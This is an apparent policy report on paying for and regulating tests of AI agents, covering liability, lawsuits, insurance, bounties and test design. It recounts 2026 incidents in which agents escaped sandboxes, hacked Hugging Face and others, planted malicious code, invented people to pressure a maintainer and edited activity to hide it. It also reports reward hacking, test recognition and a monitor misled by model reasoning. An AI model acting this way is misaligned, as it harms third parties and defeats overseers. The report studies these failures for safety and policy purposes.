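Liability, like damage to reputation, can't cost a company more than it is worth. A company worth $1 billion would value the same test at about $1.2 million if it faced strict liability and its victims could always prove their case. A large developer might move its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets to limit its losses, though courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

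The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any court to collect damages for or any insurer to cover. Because no one could sue successfully after such a catastrophe, he would have courts award punitive damages earlier, in smaller cases. If an agent did modest harm in a way that revealed its developer was also running an uninsurable risk, the developer would pay for that risk as well, even if it had acted without malice.

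In a simplified form, the punitive award would be

D = p × H / q

where p is the chance of the uninsurable catastrophe, H is its harm, and q is the chance that a smaller incident reveals the risk and leads to a successful lawsuit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm and a 10% chance of causing a revealing incident first. The award would be $10 billion. A 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer as much on average as a 0.1% chance of paying $1 trillion, and the developer can actually pay it.

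The developer could respond by preventing the small incidents without reducing the large danger. Weil would therefore award higher damages when the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large one. A case in which an agent escapes its sandbox and harms another company's server is a good candidate for a higher award, because better containment would reduce both risks.

This is the most promising liability proposal for distant threats, since it makes a near miss expensive, but it doesn't cover dangers that give no warning. If the chance of a revealing incident were 1%, the award would have to be $100 billion, and the developer's assets would again limit what it could pay. Juries would also have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and experts disagree enormously about both. And the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of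 ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the incident had done $50 million of damage, the $10 billion award would be 200 times the compensation.

### California's suit and the federal inquiry

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state statutes. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is a harm or danger to a considerable number of people.

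The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed the safeguards it puts on released models, then tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the break-in, that agents had already escaped. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

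OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that California's suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No ruling or other step in the case has become public since the state filed it.

Eight other states had sued OpenAI on October 14. Those suits concern ChatGPT's risks to children and other vulnerable users, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*. California's suit is much more relevant to early testing, because it concerns unreleased models and people who never bought anything from OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, the California Attorney General objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, a cost that an economist would call an externality.

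California is seeking small penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI would owe $400,000. The court would have to count 2,840 violations for the penalties to reach the $14.2 million that a developer saves by skipping the $20 million test. The other remedies could cost far more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order that delayed a release by three weeks would cost the developer in the earlier example $141 million.

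The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been investigating AI companies since the summer. It confirmed the inquiry on September 30 (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and a spokesperson told CBS News that it was investigating possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no action against either company (Infobae, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*, 2026).

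An investigation can cost a developer money before anyone has proved a violation. Infobae reports that Anthropic warned investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test go on to hack someone (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

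However, deception law can discourage companies from making public promises about safety. OpenAI is exposed partly because it told the public that its tests were safe, and the state would have had less basis for a claim against a company that had promised nothing. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry also covers METR. If outside testers like METR have to hire lawyers whenever they examine an incident, fewer may want the work.

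### What an insurer can reward

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers use test scores when setting premiums, charge less for better safeguards, and run or require regular red teaming. An insurer can also refuse cover to a company that won't test. This has worked before with electricity, whose new hazards led American insurers to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894.

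How much an insurer will pay for a test depends on the most it could lose. Suppose the developer has $5 billion of cover. The $20 million test lowers the chance of the $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, which saves the insurer $10 million on average, so it could cut the premium by at most that much. The cover would have to exceed $10 billion before a discount alone could pay for the test. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they work together. The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents, and many other contributors work for insurers and brokers, so the estimate may be optimistic.

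Timing is also a problem because business insurance usually runs for a year. A company that insures a developer only for 2027 gains nothing from a test that year for a risk that would not cause a disaster until 2029. Premiums would give the developer a reason to test in 2027 only if it expected later insurers to demand the test and charge more if it had waited. Premiums are therefore much better at rewarding tests of an agent already in use than tests of its successors.

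### Losses that arrive together

Insurance costs less when losses are independent. Suppose that 1,000 companies each run an agent with a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million loss, so losses average $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, an insurer with $200 million in reserve can pay every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the companies use the same model and their agents always fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as much in reserve. If investors want an extra 8% a year for tying up their money, that adds $16 million a year to premiums in the first case and $800 million in the second.

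The second case is uncomfortably realistic. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

Past claims are little help in setting premiums. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster each year will get through ten years without one about 90% of the time, and an agent with a 0.1% chance will do so 99% of the time, so ten years without a disaster would hardly help an insurer tell them apart. Agents also change quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year, and last year's claims involve agents that companies no longer use. For this reason, they want insurers to rely on tests, which can be run on an agent just before a company starts using it.

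They want specialists to write formal disaster scenarios for losses across many agents. These would cover single points of failure, dependence on a few suppliers, and failures that emerge only when many agents interact. Insurers would track how many of their policies depend on the same models. An industry research body, similar to the one American insurers set up for road safety, would study how to make agents safe when companies run them in large numbers.

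This could give insurers a reason to test for failures that no single customer would notice. An insurer that covers thousands of suppliers against lost business might see from its claims that shopping agents were emptying the suppliers' stock, and pay for a test. But the test would also benefit the insurer's rivals, and Trout and colleagues admit that parts of their plan are public goods that need the whole industry to cooperate.

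### Who covers agents now

Most insurance coverage for harm caused by AI agents is unintended. Trout and colleagues call it "silent coverage". Older cyber and liability policies don't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for harm it didn't consider when setting the premium. An insurer that doesn't know it is covering an agent has no reason to ask how the agent was tested. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

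Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability policies through Lloyd's in 2025. These products mainly protect businesses against AI tools that work badly. AI developers have far less cover than a catastrophe would require. In October 2025 the Financial Times cited people who put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, and another person who said it was much lower.

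Excluding a loss from insurance can encourage a developer to test if the developer could afford to pay for the loss itself. It does little if the loss is too large for the developer to pay. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. That may be prudent, but covering those losses would give insurers the most reason to test a widely used model.

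For the worst disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop, which is a promise by the state to pay losses above a certain level. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress created a backstop the following year. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster with only about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy trillions if insurers withdrew in the same way.

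A free government backstop would weaken developers' incentive to test, because taxpayers would pay for harm that the developer might otherwise have to cover. To avoid this, the state would have to charge for the backstop or offer it only to companies that pass specified tests. If five developers formed a mutual insurer and shared every loss equally, each would pay for only a fifth of the damage from its own agents, which would weaken its reason to test them. But each would also pay for a fifth of the damage from its rivals' agents, so it would want to know how the rivals had tested them. American nuclear operators share losses in a similar way, and an accident at one plant can oblige all of them to contribute.

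### Paying people to find faults

Funders can pay for a test directly, whether or not anyone would be liable for the harm.

| Payment | What the funder pays for | Who bears the cost of failure | Use against distant threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | A fault in an existing system | The searcher | Low, unless outsiders can reach unreleased agents |
| Prize | The best entry by a deadline | The contestants | Fair, if judges can recognise a good test |
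| Research grant | Work, whatever it finds | The funder | High, but the funder must choose the right people |
| Promise to buy | A test that meets a standard fixed in advance | The test's builders | High, if someone can write the standard |

Some bounty programmes already cover AI agents. In October 2025, Google opened a reward programme for AI faults that offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something harmful with a victim's account. In a contest that year, the company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute offered about $170,000 in prizes for attacks on 22 agents. Contestants succeeded more than 60,000 times, so the prizes averaged less than $3 per success. These programmes mostly pay for attacks that hijack an agent, which customers would often notice even without a bounty.

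In August 2025, OpenAI came closer to addressing the risks of future autonomous agents with a $500,000 contest to find faults in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The faults it asked contestants to look for included deception, sabotage and the ability to recognise tests. Contestants could download the model and examine its inner workings, which they couldn't do with an agent whose weights the company hadn't released.

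Payments for findings are small compared with the cost of serious testing. EquiStamp estimated one unpublished software flaw at $50,000 to $100,000, so someone who found one with an agent's help could earn more by selling it than by claiming Google's top reward. Grants are larger. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, offered up to £1 million for each research project, but even that would cover only a small part of a $20 million test.

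A promise to buy is the least familiar of the four. Suppose a new test would cost $20 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. With grants, the funder pays $20 million for every attempt, or an average of about $67 million for each success. With a promise, the funder pays nothing until a test works, but it must promise at least that much or nobody will try. The average cost is the same, and the funder no longer has to guess which team will succeed. However, if teams think there is a 25% chance that the funder won't pay, the promise must rise to about $89 million.

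The best-known promise to buy a product in advance was made in 2009, when governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had nearly finished those vaccines by then, so the case shows that such a promise can speed up production, but it is weaker evidence that one can lead to the invention of something nobody yet knows how to make.

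Vaccines are also easier to judge than a test for collusion between future agents, because a funder that promises to buy such a test has to recognise a good one before those agents exist. One possibility is to try the tests on deliberately misaligned models, such as Hacker-Opus. A separate team could plant hidden faults in some models and leave others alone, and the funder would buy any test that distinguished the two groups. A test could detect planted faults and still miss natural ones, so the funder might hold back part of the payment until the test had worked on later agents.

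### Extra months of sales for testing medicines in children

Medicine provides a precedent for paying a company to test its own product. Drug companies had little reason to test adult medicines in children because children are a small market. In 1997 Congress offered a company six more months without generic competition if it carried out the studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requested. The company gets the six months whatever the studies find, even if the medicine does not work in children.

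The programme produced many trials and new instructions for treating children, at a high price. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2018), Michael Sinha and colleagues examined 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. The median cost of the trials was $36.4 million, and the median net return to the company was $176 million. Patients and insurers paid for this because cheaper generics arrived later. The reward also depends on how well the medicine sells to adults. In an earlier sample of nine drugs, Jennifer Li and colleagues reported in *JAMA* (2007) that one company lost $8.9 million and another gained $508 million. A company therefore has most reason to test its best-selling medicines, which may not be the ones that children most need.

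To apply this approach to AI, a government would need something equally valuable to offer. AI developers have no expiring patents that hold back generic copies, and six more months of exclusive sales would be worth little in an industry where OpenAI replaced its flagship in about two months. Government contracts or quicker permits for data centres might work instead. The reward would have to increase with the danger that a test addresses, because a reward that increased with sales would favour agents already in use. The government would also need an agency that knew which tests to request, as the FDA does. The feature most worth copying is that the company earns the reward for completing the test properly, whatever the test finds.

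### Liability relief for nanotechnology

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, proposed limited protection from lawsuits for manufacturers of products containing nanomaterials if they studied the risks before and after sale. Nanomaterials are engineered particles so small that some may pass from the lungs into the blood. Dana shares Wagner's view that manufacturers avoid research when victims couldn't trace their injuries without it, and adds that the problem is worse when courts hold manufacturers liable only for risks they knew about. If an AI agent quietly copied itself to a stranger's server, victims could easily be unable to trace their injuries without such research, and courts could easily hold the developer liable only for risks it knew about.

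Under Dana's proposal, the protection would cover claims that a company had failed to test or monitor its product, but a company that learned of a danger and did nothing could still be sued. Congress would define the protection by statute, regulators would oversee the research, and the main results would be public. Every company would have to carry liability insurance so that victims could still be compensated, and companies that did the research would get subsidised premiums. Because companies may hesitate to go first, early participants might receive extra benefits.

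The protection alone might not be enough. In the earlier example of a free test, testing left the developer $2.6 million worse off because it would have to fix any fault it found. Dana's protection wouldn't change that, since it doesn't cover known faults, but an insurance subsidy worth more than $2.6 million would. The protection is more valuable when tests are unreliable. Without it, a developer might pay for a careful test and still face a lawsuit for negligent testing over a fault the test missed.

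The bargain would work in AI only if developers avoid tests largely because they fear lawsuits, and ordinary neglect is probably the more common reason. Developers would also have to face enough liability to want relief from it, which is doubtful while courts haven't decided whether an AI system is a product. And regulators would have to know enough to reject a weak test. Dana answers that offering relief gives regulators the leverage to demand information, and that outside scientists could check published methods. California's SB 813 would have offered AI developers a similar bargain, with private certifiers in place of regulators.

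The bargain also depends on tests that work. In 2006 a group of scientists estimated in *Nature* that it would take 5 to 15 years to develop and validate tests for the toxicity of nanomaterials, and Dana expected hundreds or thousands of products to reach the market before then. Tests for collusion between future agents are at a similarly early stage. If a government offered relief for running them now, it could protect developers from lawsuits in return for tests that can't detect collusion. It would do better to pay for the methods first, through grants or a promise to buy them, and offer relief once somebody has shown that they work.

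## What tests of today's systems can show, and the harm tests can do

A funder that wants to buy a test for collusion between the shopping agents of 2029 can only try it on the agents of 2026. Suppose testers let a hundred present-day agents trade in a simulated market, and none of them collude. The testers can conclude that later agents won't collude in real markets only if three things are true:

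- The simulated market is enough like a real one.
- Today's agents are enough like the later ones.
- The agents behave in the test as they would outside it.

If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the conclusion holds only about half the time.

The setting in which a model is tested can greatly change the result. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company measured how often a model attacks the computer systems around it during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. A test without them would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to those customers. But OpenAI ran its own tests without them, so the higher rate was the relevant one for those tests.

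Differences between models also make test results hard to generalize. Skills tend to grow from one model to the next, which lets METR extrapolate task horizons, but tendencies change less regularly. Anthropic gave eight of its models coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 35%, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The rate generally fell in newer models, but anyone who used Opus 4.8's rate to predict Mythos 5's would have guessed too low.

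### Skills, simulations and deliberately faulty models

Researchers can study a danger before it arises by measuring the separate skills it would require. ExploitGym, for example, tests one skill that an escaping agent might need. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Before July 2026, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. That month, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks began to pool their work, and together they broke into another company. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the unsolved 198. The earlier score came from agents working alone, so it didn't show what many agents could do together. It is also an uncertain measure of skill, because some of the tasks may have no solution.

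Researchers can use a simulated setting to watch an agent use several skills at once, with no real victims. Anthropic built a hacking exercise on a simulated internet, with an AI auditor playing everyone the agent met. The agent could finish only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did at least one severely harmful thing, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5.

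These rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because the auditor keeps trying to bring out bad behavior. Nobody knows how often customers give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits, so the experiment can't show how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use. Simulations are still the only acceptable way to study some dangers. *Behavioral Red Teaming* put agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o into a simulated crisis, in which some of the AIs chose to develop and release harmful biological agents against people.

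Researchers can also train a model to have the fault they want to study. Anthropic suspected that its models had learned bad habits from reward hacking (earning a high score on a task without doing what its designer intended). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model on 80 of the company's training environments in which models had cheated or could have. They then ran the model through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with attacks made easy so that the result would reflect willingness more than skill. The model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (uncertainty range 26% to 52%), while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

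This is good evidence that cheating in training *can* make a model willing to attack outsiders, but it doesn't establish that cheating caused the real incidents. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's behavior in its training and found no single cause. The zeros in this simulation are also less reassuring than they look, because Mythos 5 never attacked anyone in it but did severe harm in 82% of runs in the other one.

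### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual worry is that a model that recognises a test will behave better or hide what it can do. In a 2025 example, Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the real test might be whether it followed instructions, and answered correctly.

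In 2026 Anthropic found that in 76% of the simulated runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, the model treated the whole environment as a simulation in its written reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after stating that the environment was fake. Since they were right, the results may overstate how much harm these models would do with real people. However, Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation during an incident on the real internet.

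A model's statement that it is in a test may be an excuse, so Anthropic reran the models from points in the real incidents with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was authorised, and it acted against the target in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. Permission had a much larger effect, as a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23% and an instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

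These figures come from a few hacking exercises, so they don't show how often models recognise tests in general. They also depend on what models write, which can mislead the people and software reading it. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

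### Why passing a thousand tests may mean little

A model can behave well only during tests without having a plan or a mind. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out how much a test shows about an AI system that acts this way.

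In one thought experiment, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes code with a deliberate security hole in any of them. If it is released, customers use it 10,000 times. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. A misaligned assistant scores a point for every hole it gets into customers' code, and nothing if the company doesn't release it.

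If the assistant can't distinguish tests from real use, it has to pick one probability p of inserting a hole and apply it everywhere. Its expected score is

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing. The table compares this with other assumptions. Its last row applies their model to an assistant that recognises 1% of real uses for certain, perhaps because they contain something no tester would have invented.

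| A misaligned assistant | Chance it passes | Chance an assistant that passed is misaligned | Holes in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts holes in 1% of tasks, whatever happens | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't distinguish tests from use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Recognises only 1% of real uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |

Passing the tests is excellent evidence of safety if the assistant misbehaves at a fixed rate, but no evidence if it always recognises tests. More tests don't always help. With 2,000 tests, an assistant that can't distinguish them from real use still passes 37% of the time, though it inserts only about five holes after release. The assistant in the last row behaves perfectly until it sees an unmistakable sign of real use, so no number of tests will catch it. With 1,000 tests, this becomes its best strategy once more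 than about one in a thousand real uses contains such a sign.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such simple models as descriptions of real systems. It is also doubtful that today's AI systems are this strategic. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, and no attempts to conceal evidence. But during a British government test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and, when people challenged the code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It concealed evidence in the service of a task, which is far less strategic than behaving well through a thousand tests in order to misbehave later.

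A bad result is still useful evidence even if the agent recognised the test, because an agent that breaks into a test server has the skill to do it.

Testers can make a good result more informative by making the test more like real use. The easiest way is to include parts of the real world, such as the internet, but then the agent can do real harm.

### The accidents of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training a research model for internal use. Agents that it meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI cleaned up the affected system and restarted its hacking tests. By July 8 the agents were communicating again, and between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained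 passwords and some private data. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 agent actions, according to a commentary in SC Media.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company announced its involvement on July 21. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going to satisfy a scoring rule they had read about online. OpenAI's version of the test didn't use that rule, so the break-in could not have improved those agents' scores.

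OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by publication hadn't noticed anything.

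On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that the review had missed, Infosecurity Magazine reported. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models' output had described their environment as a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and had been reckless.

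Anthropic's four incidents all happened in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup left it open. In one exercise, the name of an invented company matched a real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single exercise, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three separate exercises. It adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot.

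The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave AI agents open internet access in a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no evidence of lasting harm but admits that such harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

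### Too late, or too careless

In these events, developers arguably found the dangers too late. Anthropic discovered the January break-in seven months afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Outsiders have examined only part of what happened because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only July 7 to 13. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same faults in earlier models, but had never tested models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

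Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, go further and argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is true of Anthropic's, but the victim of the Hugging Face attack disclosed it first. They want licensed outside organisations to verify safety, and Freedman's own organisation promotes a market for this.

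The other reading is that testing needs its own safety budget. Developers switch off safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do, so an agent may be more dangerous in a test than when a customer uses it. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy that spring, but that effort overlooked evaluations.

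The externality that discourages testing also discourages testing safely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the $20 million test has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $500 million. Containment and monitoring that cost $2 million and prevent nine tenths of such accidents would prevent an average of $4.5 million in harm. A developer that bears 5% of the harm would save only $225,000, so it would not pay for these precautions. It would pay for them if it expected to bear more than about 44% of the harm. Developers may now realistically expect to bear that much, since people know whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and California has sued. Even without these precautions, the test would be well worth running, because the average of $5 million in accidental damage is far less than the $183 million the test is worth to society.

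Carelessness explains the accidents better than late testing does, because the companies already had safeguards that would have stopped or shortened several of them, although late testing explains why nobody had turned those safeguards on. Running more of the same tests a year earlier might have caused the accidents earlier too, though weaker agents would probably have done less damage. The cost of testing a highly autonomous agent early therefore has to include the cost of containing it.

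Anthropic paused outside hacking tests that summer and now asks the testers to seal the test environment by default, check that each task has a solution, state what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. SC Media's commentary adds that testers should keep a dated record of each run's setup, so they can tell which customers' tests were affected when they find a fault.

These precautions can make a test less informative. Irregular argues that some exercises need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A sealed environment may also be easier for a model to recognise as a test. An agent that stays within limits when testers state them clearly may overstep them when a customer forgets to state any. Testers could run the test with both clear and vague instructions, using much tighter containment for the vague ones, but that takes time, and Irregular says it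 usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

### Tests that help to build the skill

Building a test for a dangerous skill may help developers create agents that have it. To measure hacking, testers write hundreds of hard exercises and a program that scores the answers. Developers train agents by trial and error on the same kind of material, so a company could train agents on the test. Even if it doesn't, a published score gives researchers a target, and testers trying to get the best performance from a model may find better ways to organise its work. Publishing a test can also help agents cheat. After reaching the internet, some of OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's paper and code and learned how its scoring worked.

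Developers could use a test's exercises to train their agents in the skill being tested. A new hacking test probably adds little to what a company can do, because a company that wants a better programmer already has good reason to build similar exercises, and far more money than most testers. The risk is greater for skills that few developers would otherwise train, such as copying a model to another machine or colluding without leaving a record. Testers can reduce it by keeping the exercises private, giving the developer only the results it needs, and forbidding the developer by contract to train on the exercises.

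Propensity tests raise less concern because they examine what an agent does with skills it already has. Tests that use deliberately faulty models are an exception. These models need especially careful guarding, since anyone who stole one would have a capable agent trained to cheat.

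## Dividing a testing budget between present and distant threats

Suppose a public funder has $65 million to spend on testing AI agents. It could test whether web pages can hijack the agents people use today, or whether the agents of 2030 would take over other people's computers while working unattended. A test prevents harm only if somebody has time to act on the result, so the funder has to consider that time as well as the amount of possible harm.

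### Why a later danger can need an earlier test

Lead time is the time between a warning from a test and when the danger becomes real. If the lead time is shorter than repairs take, the warning comes too late to prevent all the harm. Engineers might need a month to train an agent to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, so a month's warning would be enough. A month would be little use for the precautions that Clymer, Duan and colleagues recommend, most of which take more than two years to prepare.

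The latest date to start work on a test is the date when the danger arrives, minus the time for repairs and the time it takes to build the test. With invented dates:

| Threat | Danger arrives | Time for repairs | Time to build the test | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages hijack shopping agents | June 2027 | 1 month | 2 months | March 2027 |
| Unattended agents take over outside computers | January 2030 | 30 months | 12 months | July 2026 |
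| Agents from different companies collude | January 2031 | 12 months | 24 months | January 2028 |

In December 2026, this funder has three months left before it must start on the hijacking test. It is already five months late in starting on the takeover test, even though the danger of a takeover arrives more than two years after the hijackings.

A late warning can still be useful, because a developer can often switch an agent off much faster than repair it. Switching it off works if the agent runs on the developer's own servers, but not if it has already copied itself elsewhere.

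### A rule for ranking tests

The value formula from the $20 million example gives what a test is worth to whoever pays for it. A public funder also has to subtract whatever firms would have done without its money. It can rank tests by

score = p × H × d × f × (1 − s) / c

where p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm, d is the chance that the test finds the fault, and f is the chance that people then fix it in time. The share of this work that firms would fund anyway is s, and c is the cost. The score is the expected harm avoided per dollar of public money, so a test that scores below 1 isn't worth buying. The rule leaves out discounting, which makes little difference over a few years at society's rate of 3%.

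In one hypothetical threat, Threat A, criminals hijack agents that are already in common use. In another, Threat B, agents working unattended seize other people's money and computing power.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 2% |
| Harm | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Found and fixed in time | 60% | 5% (10% found, half of those fixed in time) |
| Cost of the test | $5 million | $10 million |
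| Harm avoided per dollar, ignoring firms | $12 | $5 |
| Share that firms would fund anyway | 80% | 10% |
| Harm avoided per dollar of public money | $2.40 | $4.50 |

The test for Threat A prevents more harm per dollar, but firms would do most of that testing themselves because customers complain about hijackings. Public money therefore does more good when it is spent on testing for Threat B.

This result is fragile. If the chance of Threat B is 0.5% instead of 2%, its score falls to about 1.1, and A again scores higher. The scores are equal when B's chance is about 1.1%, and nobody can estimate the chance of such a danger precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that. Lead time matters about as much. If starting a year earlier raised the share of faults fixed in time from 50% to 80%, B would score 7.2. If a delay cut the share to 20%, B would score 1.8, less than A.

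The share of testing that firms would fund anyway is also hard to measure. Firms have a reason to understate it, since a firm that expects the public to pay for a test can stop paying for it. A funder could reduce this problem by checking what firms spent before it announced its programme.

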